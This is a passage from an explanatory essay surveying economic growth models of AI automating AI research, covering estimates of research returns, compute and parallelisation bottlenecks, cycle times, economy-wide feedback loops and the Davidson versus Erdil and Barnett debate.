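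The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also leaves out any sudden jump in research labour at the moment of full automation, which would make progress faster from the start.

However, a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but models usually include λ to account for researchers duplicating one another's work, which would put λ below 1. With the same r, the 17 months would become 23 if λ were 1, and about three years if it were 0.6.

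When software and research effort both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past data but can learn very little about either one separately. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6. Forecasters therefore know even less about how quickly progress would accelerate than about whether it would accelerate.

### Three simulations

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can do all the research on AI software. They draw three uncertain numbers at random for each run:

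- the immediate speed-up from full automation, between 2-fold and 32-fold
- the initial value of r, between 0.4 and 3.6
- the distance to the limits of software on a fixed stock of chips, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude

r falls as software approaches its limits, so every explosion eventually ends. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a tenfold rise in effective compute, roughly the recent annual gain from software and chips together.

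The 60% figure depends heavily on the immediate speed-up. If software accounted for half of recent progress, measured in orders of magnitude, and full automation made software research eight times as fast, software alone would deliver four years' progress in the first year, even with no further acceleration. The three-year outcome could therefore happen even with an r slightly below 1, while the ten-year outcome usually needs a high r as well as the immediate speed-up.

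The limits are the most speculative part. They come from interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the authors accepted that the range could reasonably be much wider, which would make dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include nearer limits, which would end the explosion sooner in those runs.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, rebuilt its model in December 2025. The new model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but this helps less and less once the laboratory has no spare chips to run them on. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model rates an AI system's taste against the range among human researchers,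 and lets it keep improving beyond the best of them.

In the model's fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste alone is usually enough to keep shortening the doublings. The condition resembles the earlier one. If the number of experiments is fixed and the value of each is proportional to A^m, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m is larger than β. The simulations range from takeoffs that last months to takeoffs that stall until the laboratory gets more chips.

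This treatment avoids an odd feature of the simpler models, in which the only benefit of better AI is more identical researchers. But it replaces r with a quantity that may be even harder to measure. There is some evidence on how much researchers differ in taste, mostly from asking people in the field, but none on how far taste could improve beyond the best human.

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler model based on the AI Futures one. It leaves out research taste and treats computing power as a separate input that researchers can only partly replace. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute rises, and people concentrate on the rest. At 90% automation each person's work counts ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. The automated share never reaches 100%.

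Kwa's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of the simulations, AI software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, while research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Kwa intended the assumptions to be conservative.

The three simulations give such different answers partly because they start at different points. Davidson and Houlden begin on the day of full automation and give no date for it, while the other two begin with today's AI and predict how quickly automation will arrive. Davidson and Houlden also keep the stock of chips fixed, whereas Kwa's forecast assumes that computing power keeps growing, so a ten-millionfold gain in that model isn't a prediction of what software could do alone.

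The models also differ on how AI contributes to research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, AI adds labour that grows in step with the software. In the AI Futures Project's model, it mainly improves judgement, and in Kwa's, it reduces the share of work left for people. If good judgement can get far more out of each experiment, a shortage of chips matters less and the AI Futures model can produce a very fast takeoff. In Kwa's model, more labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power as easily, so the shortage holds progress back even when people do less than 1% of the work.

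## What would limit millions of automated researchers?

In the simplest models of a software intelligence explosion, automated researchers always have something useful to do, however many a laboratory can run. In practice, they might have to wait for chips to run experiments on, for people to do the work that AI can't, for one another's results, or for the next AI model to finish training.

### Compute for experiments

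AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories often use a large part of their computing power for these experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls this need for computing power one of the strongest objections to runaway software progress.

Whitfill and Wu put the objection into the idea equation. They replace the research input with a combination of research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L:

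rate of improvement = δ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β)

F is the CES formula again, with two inputs instead of many tasks. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more thinking can make up for fewer chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would allow a fixed team of humans to set off an explosion too.

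The ceiling on research effort could still be high. If compute and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour would double research effort at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but would raise it 32-fold at about 0.83. With a λ of 0.6, that 32-fold increase would make progress eight times as fast, at least until ideas became harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how laboratories respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power, and laboratories respond by using 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. They have only 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. They have no direct figures for research compute, so they assume it is always a third of training compute,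 based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The result is a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

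The same shift in spending has different implications in the two versions. Laboratories now spend a larger share of their money on computing power, which has become much cheaper relative to researchers. Buyers who do this are usually replacing something else with the cheaper product. But the largest models have grown so quickly that an experiment of that size has become more expensive relative to a researcher, and laboratories that spend a larger share on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

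Neither estimate is reliable. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changes the answer completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute were the right measure. The second estimate depends more heavily on the assumed ratio of one third, which implies that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

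They also say their robustness checks give similar results, but one check considerably weakens the case for easy substitution. When they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

The method also assumes that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of chips and labour at market prices. A company that can't hire and train people fast enough may buy more chips even if chips are a poor substitute for them. The model treats all labour as equally good, so it can't represent AI researchers who learn more from each experiment than people do.

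Eth and Davidson respond to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically also made experiments more efficient. Suppose that doubling software efficiency halves the compute needed for an experiment and doubles the number of AI researchers. Both inputs to F then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

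Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments on models of a fixed size. If laboratories use those algorithms to build ever more capable models, and test their ideas on those, they save no compute overall. They could stop making their models more capable for a while and use the saved compute to run more experiments, but that helps only if results from smaller models also hold for larger ones.

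In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the case between the two estimates, where σ is exactly 1. Extra labour always helps in this case, but how much it helps depends on labour's weight in research. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which in competitive markets would also be compute's weight. Labour would have the remaining third, so only a third of r would count towards an explosion. This cuts their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

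They also collect figures from OpenAI as an alternative to counting published papers. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew threefold. These figures imply an r slightly below 1 even before the adjustment for compute. But they leave out the academic research OpenAI used, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

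Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford the second test at full scale, because it requires a training run as large as those of the leading laboratories.

### Work that only people can do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link argument to research. (Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote the original weak-link paper with Aghion and Charles Jones.) Research consists of many tasks, and the model combines them with an elasticity of substitution below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI is infinitely good at everything it does, the speed-up is

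speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of today's research spending on tasks that AI still can't do)²

About two thirds of research spending goes on people, and the rest goes on machines, buildings and materials. The formula then gives these ceilings:

| What AI does infinitely well | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the work that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the work that machines already do | 2.25 times |
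| That, plus 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| That, plus 50% of human research tasks | 9 times |
| That, plus 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however capable it is. Above that share, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive machines need to be. If AI takes over 60% of tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they have to become only about ten times as productive.

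The elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found strong bottlenecks in all of them, with a median elasticity close to 0.5. But they measured how the abilities of different team members combine, and tasks done by people and machines may combine differently.

Jones also points to the limits of past tools, which he sums up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, which would take a person a lifetime, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, solved a very hard problem, but drug developers still have to do many experiments afterwards.

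Each of these tools does a narrow set of tasks, so they are a poor guide to AI that can take over most of a researcher's job. Jones accepts that superintelligent AI might speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Research on AI software is partly thinking, but it also needs experiments.

In Jones's model, the share of tasks that AI can do doesn't depend on how fast research advances. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), it does, because research improves AI, which can then do more of the research tasks. The share that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, each halving of this share raises the ceiling on research about sixfold. If the share halves quickly enough, the ceiling doesn't hold research back,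 and progress can accelerate forever without full automation.

AI also has to become more efficient, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1:

- **Efficiency returns:** how many times the supply of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles when cumulative research doubles.
- **Capability returns:** how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles.

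Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. In the simplest models, by contrast, enough first-year computer science students could outperform the world's best AI researcher.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from data on how long different tasks take people and from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, which has been doubling every four to seven months. The estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress explodes in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

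On these numbers, human-only tasks probably wouldn't stop an explosion. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But METR's tasks may be easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job, in which case the estimated capability returns are too high. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage of compute for either would lower the probability of an explosion below 49%.

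The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than everything else in the model combined. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Dividing up the work

Duplicating a discovery, unlike duplicating a factory, adds almost nothing, so more researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited amount of research effort can be used this way at any moment.

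The idea equation includes a penalty for duplicated effort, λ, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go, so with enough researchers, a century of progress could take an afternoon. At a λ of 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast.

Trammell gives the example of trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers worked on it, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

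Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. It includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, usable research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. There are three possible outcomes after full automation:

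| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort grows | The explosion happens as in the usual models |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technology being developed | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

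In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer enough. Under the idea equation, usable research effort has to double more than once for every r doublings of software efficiency. If r is 2, the break-even point is one doubling of usable effort for every two doublings of efficiency. If r is 1.2, it is five doublings of effort for every six of efficiency. The closer r is to 1, the smaller the coordination problems that can prevent an explosion.

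More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but many steps within an experiment still have to wait for earlier ones. A laboratory also couldn't try every possible model and keep the best, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) combinations.

Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, so they don't need years of education. They can share code and experimental results directly, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Developers might eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team, but at present they are much less varied, which is a serious weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and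 one Bohr.

Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, followed by a new limit. If the increase is large enough, software could improve enormously before the new limit matters.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the stricter view that AI systems can divide up routine work, such as tuning a model's settings, but that new insights have to come one after another, so extra copies don't speed those up. Faster thinking would still help, because an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days.

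Extra copies seem to help at least somewhat, because they can pursue different ideas at the same time. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) examined this strategy for the US Air Force, drawing on research suggesting that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheap stages of development. By the same logic, automated researchers could try many ideas on small models and test only the best on large ones.

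Hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be divided up. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, in which case past data contain little information about the limit. To find it, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The experiment would show at what team size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the time helps separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

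### The time one cycle takes

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to finish an improvement before they can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It can be seconds for a change to the software that surrounds a model, months for a better way of training one, or decades for a new method of making chips.

The idea equation ignores these delays because it treats progress as continuous, which makes it easy to produce a singularity (growth to infinity in finite time). Even a continuous model can avoid one if each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ord's equation for this case is

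rate of change of A = A × log A

Suppose A starts growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. It reaches about 6 times its starting level after one year, 600 times after two and 200 million times after three, but it never becomes infinite. If the growth rate instead rose in proportion to A, A would become infinite after exactly one year. Ord thinks the slower version is plausible if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number.

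Generation times make singularities much harder to produce. If each cycle takes at least a month, at most 60 cycles fit into five years. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after five years, however large the improvements are.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the improvement cycles shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if the cycles take one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, and there is no singularity even if each improvement is vastly larger than the last.

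Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs, and therefore the cycle. Ord agrees that this could happen for a while, but expects every useful kind of cycle to reach some minimum length. Growth would speed up as AI took over the research and the cycles became shorter. Once the cycles stopped shrinking, growth could settle at a steady exponential rate, much faster than today's, and then level off as the software approached its limits.

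This is a good argument against taking the infinities literally, but it offers little reassurance about safety. Ord points out that even steady progress at ten times the human rate would fit a decade of AI development into each year. The argument also implies that accelerating growth is not a sign of an approaching singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would never become infinitely good.

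### Speed limits and ceilings

None of these four limits sets a maximum on how good AI software can eventually become. If a shortage of chips holds research effort constant, β is 0.3, and software is initially improving fast enough to double in a year, the idea equation implies that it would be about 11 times as good after five years and 240 times as good after twenty. This is far slower than doubling every year, but under the equation the software would keep improving without an upper limit.

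| Limit | Effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Slows progress, and can prevent an explosion | Two estimates from 27 observations, with opposite results |
| Tasks only people can do | Slow progress until AI takes over more of them | Indirect estimates from human research teams and METR's time horizons |
| Difficulty of dividing up research | Slows progress, and can prevent an explosion | Almost none |
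| Time for one cycle | Prevents a singularity, but still allows very fast growth | No systematic measurements |
| Limits of the software itself | Cap the final level | Rough guesses |

How far an intelligence explosion can go depends on how much better algorithms can get on a given stock of chips, which Davidson and Houlden estimate at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Ord lists several things that could stop an explosion earlier, including the limits of neural networks and a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. An explosion could therefore end with AI that is superhuman at some kinds of work and still mediocre at others.

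## What does growth in the wider economy add to the feedback?

A shortage of chips slows automated researchers most when nobody can buy more. If AI also raises output in the rest of the economy, companies can spend some of the extra money on chips and on research into better ones. GATE includes this effect but doesn't let AI do research, while Davidson and Houlden simulated automated research with a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson and colleagues (April 2026), combines automated research with the effect of wider economic growth.

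*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), an early set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, begins with the claim that automating AI research is "enough", because the automated researchers would then solve whatever still stops AI from doing everything else. The project set out to test this claim.

The paper treats research as a network. Software research makes AI more efficient, hardware research makes computing cheaper, and research in the rest of the economy makes ordinary production more efficient. All three can use AI labour, so a better chip speeds up research on software, medicines and the next chip. These links between research sectors form the technological loop. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips.

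### Adding the loops together

A version with only two sectors, software research and the production of goods and services, shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does 60% of the tasks in software research and 30% of those in production, and the returns to software research (r) are 1.2. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the paper's simplest case, in which the remaining human tasks never become a bottleneck. If the supply of AI labour rises by 1%:

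1. Software research effort rises by 0.6%, and software efficiency eventually rises by 1.2 times that, or 0.72%.
2. Output rises by 0.3%, once investment in buildings and machines has caught up, and the economy buys 0.3% more chips.
3. AI labour depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it rises by a further 1.02%.

The first 1% has produced slightly more than 1%, so the next round is larger and growth keeps accelerating. Neither loop could do this alone, because 0.72 and 0.3 are both below 1. The condition for explosive growth is

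(r × AI's share of software research) + AI's share of production > 1

Diminishing returns come in through r. If r were 1.1, the total would be 0.96 and each round would be smaller than the last.

Feedback still amplifies growth when the total is below 1. At a total of 0.5, the rounds add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which doubles the effect of the original push. At 0.9 they multiply it by ten, and at 1 the sum has no limit. Automation can therefore seem to do little for growth until the total is close to 1.

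The same method works with more sectors. The next table shows how much AI adds to the total by taking over 10% of the tasks in each sector. It uses returns to research of 5 for hardware, 1.2 for software and 0.32 for the rest of the economy, all within the range of the estimates already described.

| Sector | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| Hardware research | 0.50 |
| Software research | 0.12 |
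| Production of goods and services | 0.10 |
| All other research | 0.05 |

(The last figure is 0.32 divided by labour's share of income, about 0.65, because higher productivity also attracts investment. A tenth of the result is 0.05.)

Automating 10% of tasks everywhere gives a total of 0.77, so the threshold for explosive growth is about 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same threshold from their own calibration in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article about the paper. The match is partly luck, because they find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in production, while the table implies only five times. They also find that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

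Thirteen per cent is a lot of work in this model. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, each task keeps a constant share of spending, so spending on AI's work would have to equal about 13% of what workers now earn. In the United States that is around 8% of GDP, roughly ten times what the country was investing in AI in early 2026, though the comparison is rough because investment in chips isn't the same as the value of the work they do. AI would also have to take over 13% of the work in every sector, including house building and nursing, unless it took over much more than that in research.

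### A singularity within six years

For their headline result, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth then becomes infinite within six years.

The four-sector arithmetic shows what the 5% contributes, and how much depends on r:

| What AI does | Total if software r is 1.2 | Total if software r is 0.6 |
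|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| All software research, 10% elsewhere | 1.85 | 1.25 |
| Half of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 8% of every sector | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 13% of every sector | 1.00 | 0.92 |

With fixed chips and no help from other sectors, progress accelerates only if software research has an r above 1. Automating 5% of the other sectors lowers that threshold to about 0.68. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.32 reduction, and production for only 0.05.

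Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, after allowing for the chips that experiments need, go up to 0.6. With an r of 0.6 and 5% automation elsewhere, the total is 0.92, just short of the required 1. But their adjustment assumes a fixed supply of chips, whereas here a richer economy buys more of them, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. The true total would therefore be higher than 0.92, possibly above 1.

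The hardware term is large but uncertain. The r of 5 is based on decades in which chip makers could keep shrinking transistors, and returns may fall as transistors approach physical limits. Chan and colleagues also point out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Hardware research may therefore add little in the first few years of an explosion, even if it contributes a lot overall.

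A total above 1 doesn't mean that anything happens soon. In a simple case with one technology, the time to infinity is

1 ÷ (starting growth rate × sensitivity)

where the sensitivity is the percentage increase in the growth rate when the technology improves by 1%. AI software that becomes three times as efficient each year has a continuous growth rate of about 110%. At a sensitivity of 0.2 it would reach infinity in four and a half years. An economy growing at 3% would need 167 years at the same sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 0.02, even the software would need 45 years. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that growth only just past the threshold could take many decades to explode. The six-year result is so fast largely because it starts with full automation of the fastest-moving sector.

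### What the infinity means

A singularity in a growth model is the date at which its equations stop giving usable answers. Something the model leaves out, such as energy, land or the time needed to build factories, would have slowed growth before then. The six years start once AI has taken over all software research, so the result doesn't predict when that will happen.

The years before a singularity could look fairly ordinary. In the one-technology case, the growth rate has only doubled halfway to the singularity, and it is ten times its starting level when nine-tenths of the time has passed.

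A software explosion also needn't make people much richer. With AI doing 5% of the tasks in production and ordinary research, the four-sector version implies that each 1% increase in AI labour eventually raises output by about 0.075%. A millionfold increase in AI labour would raise output less than threefold. If AI labour stopped growing after 16 orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limits of software, output would end up about 16 times as high. That increase would be enormous but finite, and it would take time.

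This calculation holds AI's share of production at 5%, however good the software becomes. If much better software could also run robots, keep accounts and manage building sites, the share would rise and output would grow much faster. Whether automating AI research is "enough" depends on how quickly that share would rise, so equations that take the share as given can't test the claim.

### When the human tasks hold things back

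The 13% threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, adding AI labour makes further AI labour less useful, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They consider such bottlenecks important and omit them only from the simplest version of their model.

Suppose AI does 20% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. At first, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.2%, as before. Once AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks, while the amount of human work on the others stays the same, another 1% raises output by only about 0.02%. The economic loop is then nearly 90% weaker, and the same thing can happen inside each research sector.

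New automation can restore the effect, but to bring it back to 0.2%, AI would have to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing 71%. After another tenfold increase in the work AI does on each task, it would have to do 96%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In this example, people's share of tasks would have to shrink almost as quickly as AI labour grows.

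Whether automation will be that fast is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, say there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how tightly they would constrain progress. The article about the paper, however, describes labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of automated tasks as "all observable". Labour's share is in the national accounts, but estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1, and no statistical agency counts automated tasks. Cunningham and colleagues, whose simpler method builds on this paper, leave measuring the economic loop to future work.

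### Does the money come from research or from ordinary work?

Davidson and Forethought have concentrated on AI research because they expect progress to speed up there first. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, assuming no help from the rest of the economy.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all made scientific research central to their accounts of what AI would do for the world. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they argue that the same AI would be worth more in ordinary jobs.

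Erdil and Barnett start with past growth in US labour productivity, which averaged about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official estimates, private research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. They add about the same amount for public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth. Capital investment accounts for around half. Spending is also weighted towards capital, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion for private research.

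Automating ordinary labour offers a much larger economic gain than automating research. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is around five times the effect of 1% more research. They allow that the official figures may be too low, but even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as some economists assume, 1% more research would raise output by 0.3%, half the effect of labour. A company that automates ordinary work can also charge for it, whereas much of the benefit of research goes to other firms.

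Erdil and Barnett think a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers were the only input to AI research, but they expect a shortage of computing power to stop it. If compute and researchers were as hard to substitute for each other as capital and labour are in US manufacturing, where one study found an elasticity of 0.7, the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, unlimited researchers would raise research effort only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates later that year contradicted each other and so did not settle it.

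Erdil and Barnett's last argument is about which jobs AI will be able to do first. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They conclude that AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and would already have taken many of them.

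This argument is good for medical research but much weaker for AI research, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is digital, often has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Meanwhile, most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all. So far, the order of automation looks more like the one Davidson expected, although no laboratory has automated all of AI research.

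### What the network implies for both sides

The network arithmetic supports Erdil and Barnett on ordinary research. Automating a tenth of production adds twice as much to the feedback total as automating a tenth of all other research. This two-to-one ratio is lower than their main estimate of about five to one, but it matches the ratio they get by assuming that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. They also have support from Trammell and Korinek, who conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

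Research on AI and chips is the exception. It employs too few people to make much difference to national productivity figures, so a century of data on research in general would reveal little about it. But it produces more AI labour, which every sector then uses, including AI and chip research itself. Erdil and Barnett's article discusses the software loop at length but gives much less space to chip research, which makes the largest contribution in the network model.

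The economy can also reach the threshold mainly by automating production. If AI did 90% of production, automating 2% of hardware research would bring the total to 1. If AI did all production and no research, the total would already be 1, and any technological progress by human researchers would make growth accelerate. Automating production would take longer than automating research, because a laboratory can copy software in minutes, while automating production requires building machines for many kinds of physical work.

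Some of the disagreement is about what to count. AI companies could earn most of their revenue from ordinary office work while automated research caused most of the acceleration. Erdil and Barnett could then claim to have been right about value, and Davidson about speed.

The order matters more for everyone else. If broad automation comes first, people will live through several waves of job losses before growth becomes explosive, and Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion about AI to change profoundly in that time. If research is automated first, most of the early acceleration will happen inside a few companies and barely show up in employment or GDP.

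Erdil and Barnett's case doesn't depend on AI arriving late. In an Epoch AI podcast, their estimates for milestones such as sustained growth above 5% differed by a factor of two or three. Erdil expected the later dates, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that AI able to do every remote job might arrive around 2045.

Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind and brought the dates forward somewhat. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. In the same conversation, on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%. He called this his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks it more likely than not. Erdil still thinks the evidence for a long-lasting software loop is too weak to justify high confidence, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that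 even his lower probability is high enough for the world to need a plan.

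## Is AI research already accelerating itself?

AI can speed up AI research long before it does all of that research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback already is, and whether it could keep progress accelerating if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips. Their rough answer in September 2026 was that it could not yet do so.

Cunningham and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" in their title but avoid it as a technical term because people use it for very different things. Some writers mean any contribution a technology makes to its own improvement, which covers almost every technology in history. Others mean AI that has completely taken over its own development. Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs stop growing.

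In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, full automation may not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than the machines improve. If the feedback is strong enough, acceleration can also begin while people still do part of the work. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

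### Multiplying along the loops

The method starts with a diagram in which each quantity is a point, with an arrow to everything it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of that loop. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one, algorithms keep improving at an accelerating rate.

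The baseline model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how quickly researchers find the next improvement. The strength of this effect is 1 − β in the notation of the idea equation. In the second, the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The table compares two hypothetical laboratories that differ only in how much capable AI helps their research.

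| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loop (1 − β) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of 1% better algorithms on capabilities | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Effect of 1% more capability on the speed of discovery | 1.2% | 2% |
| Core loop | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.2 |

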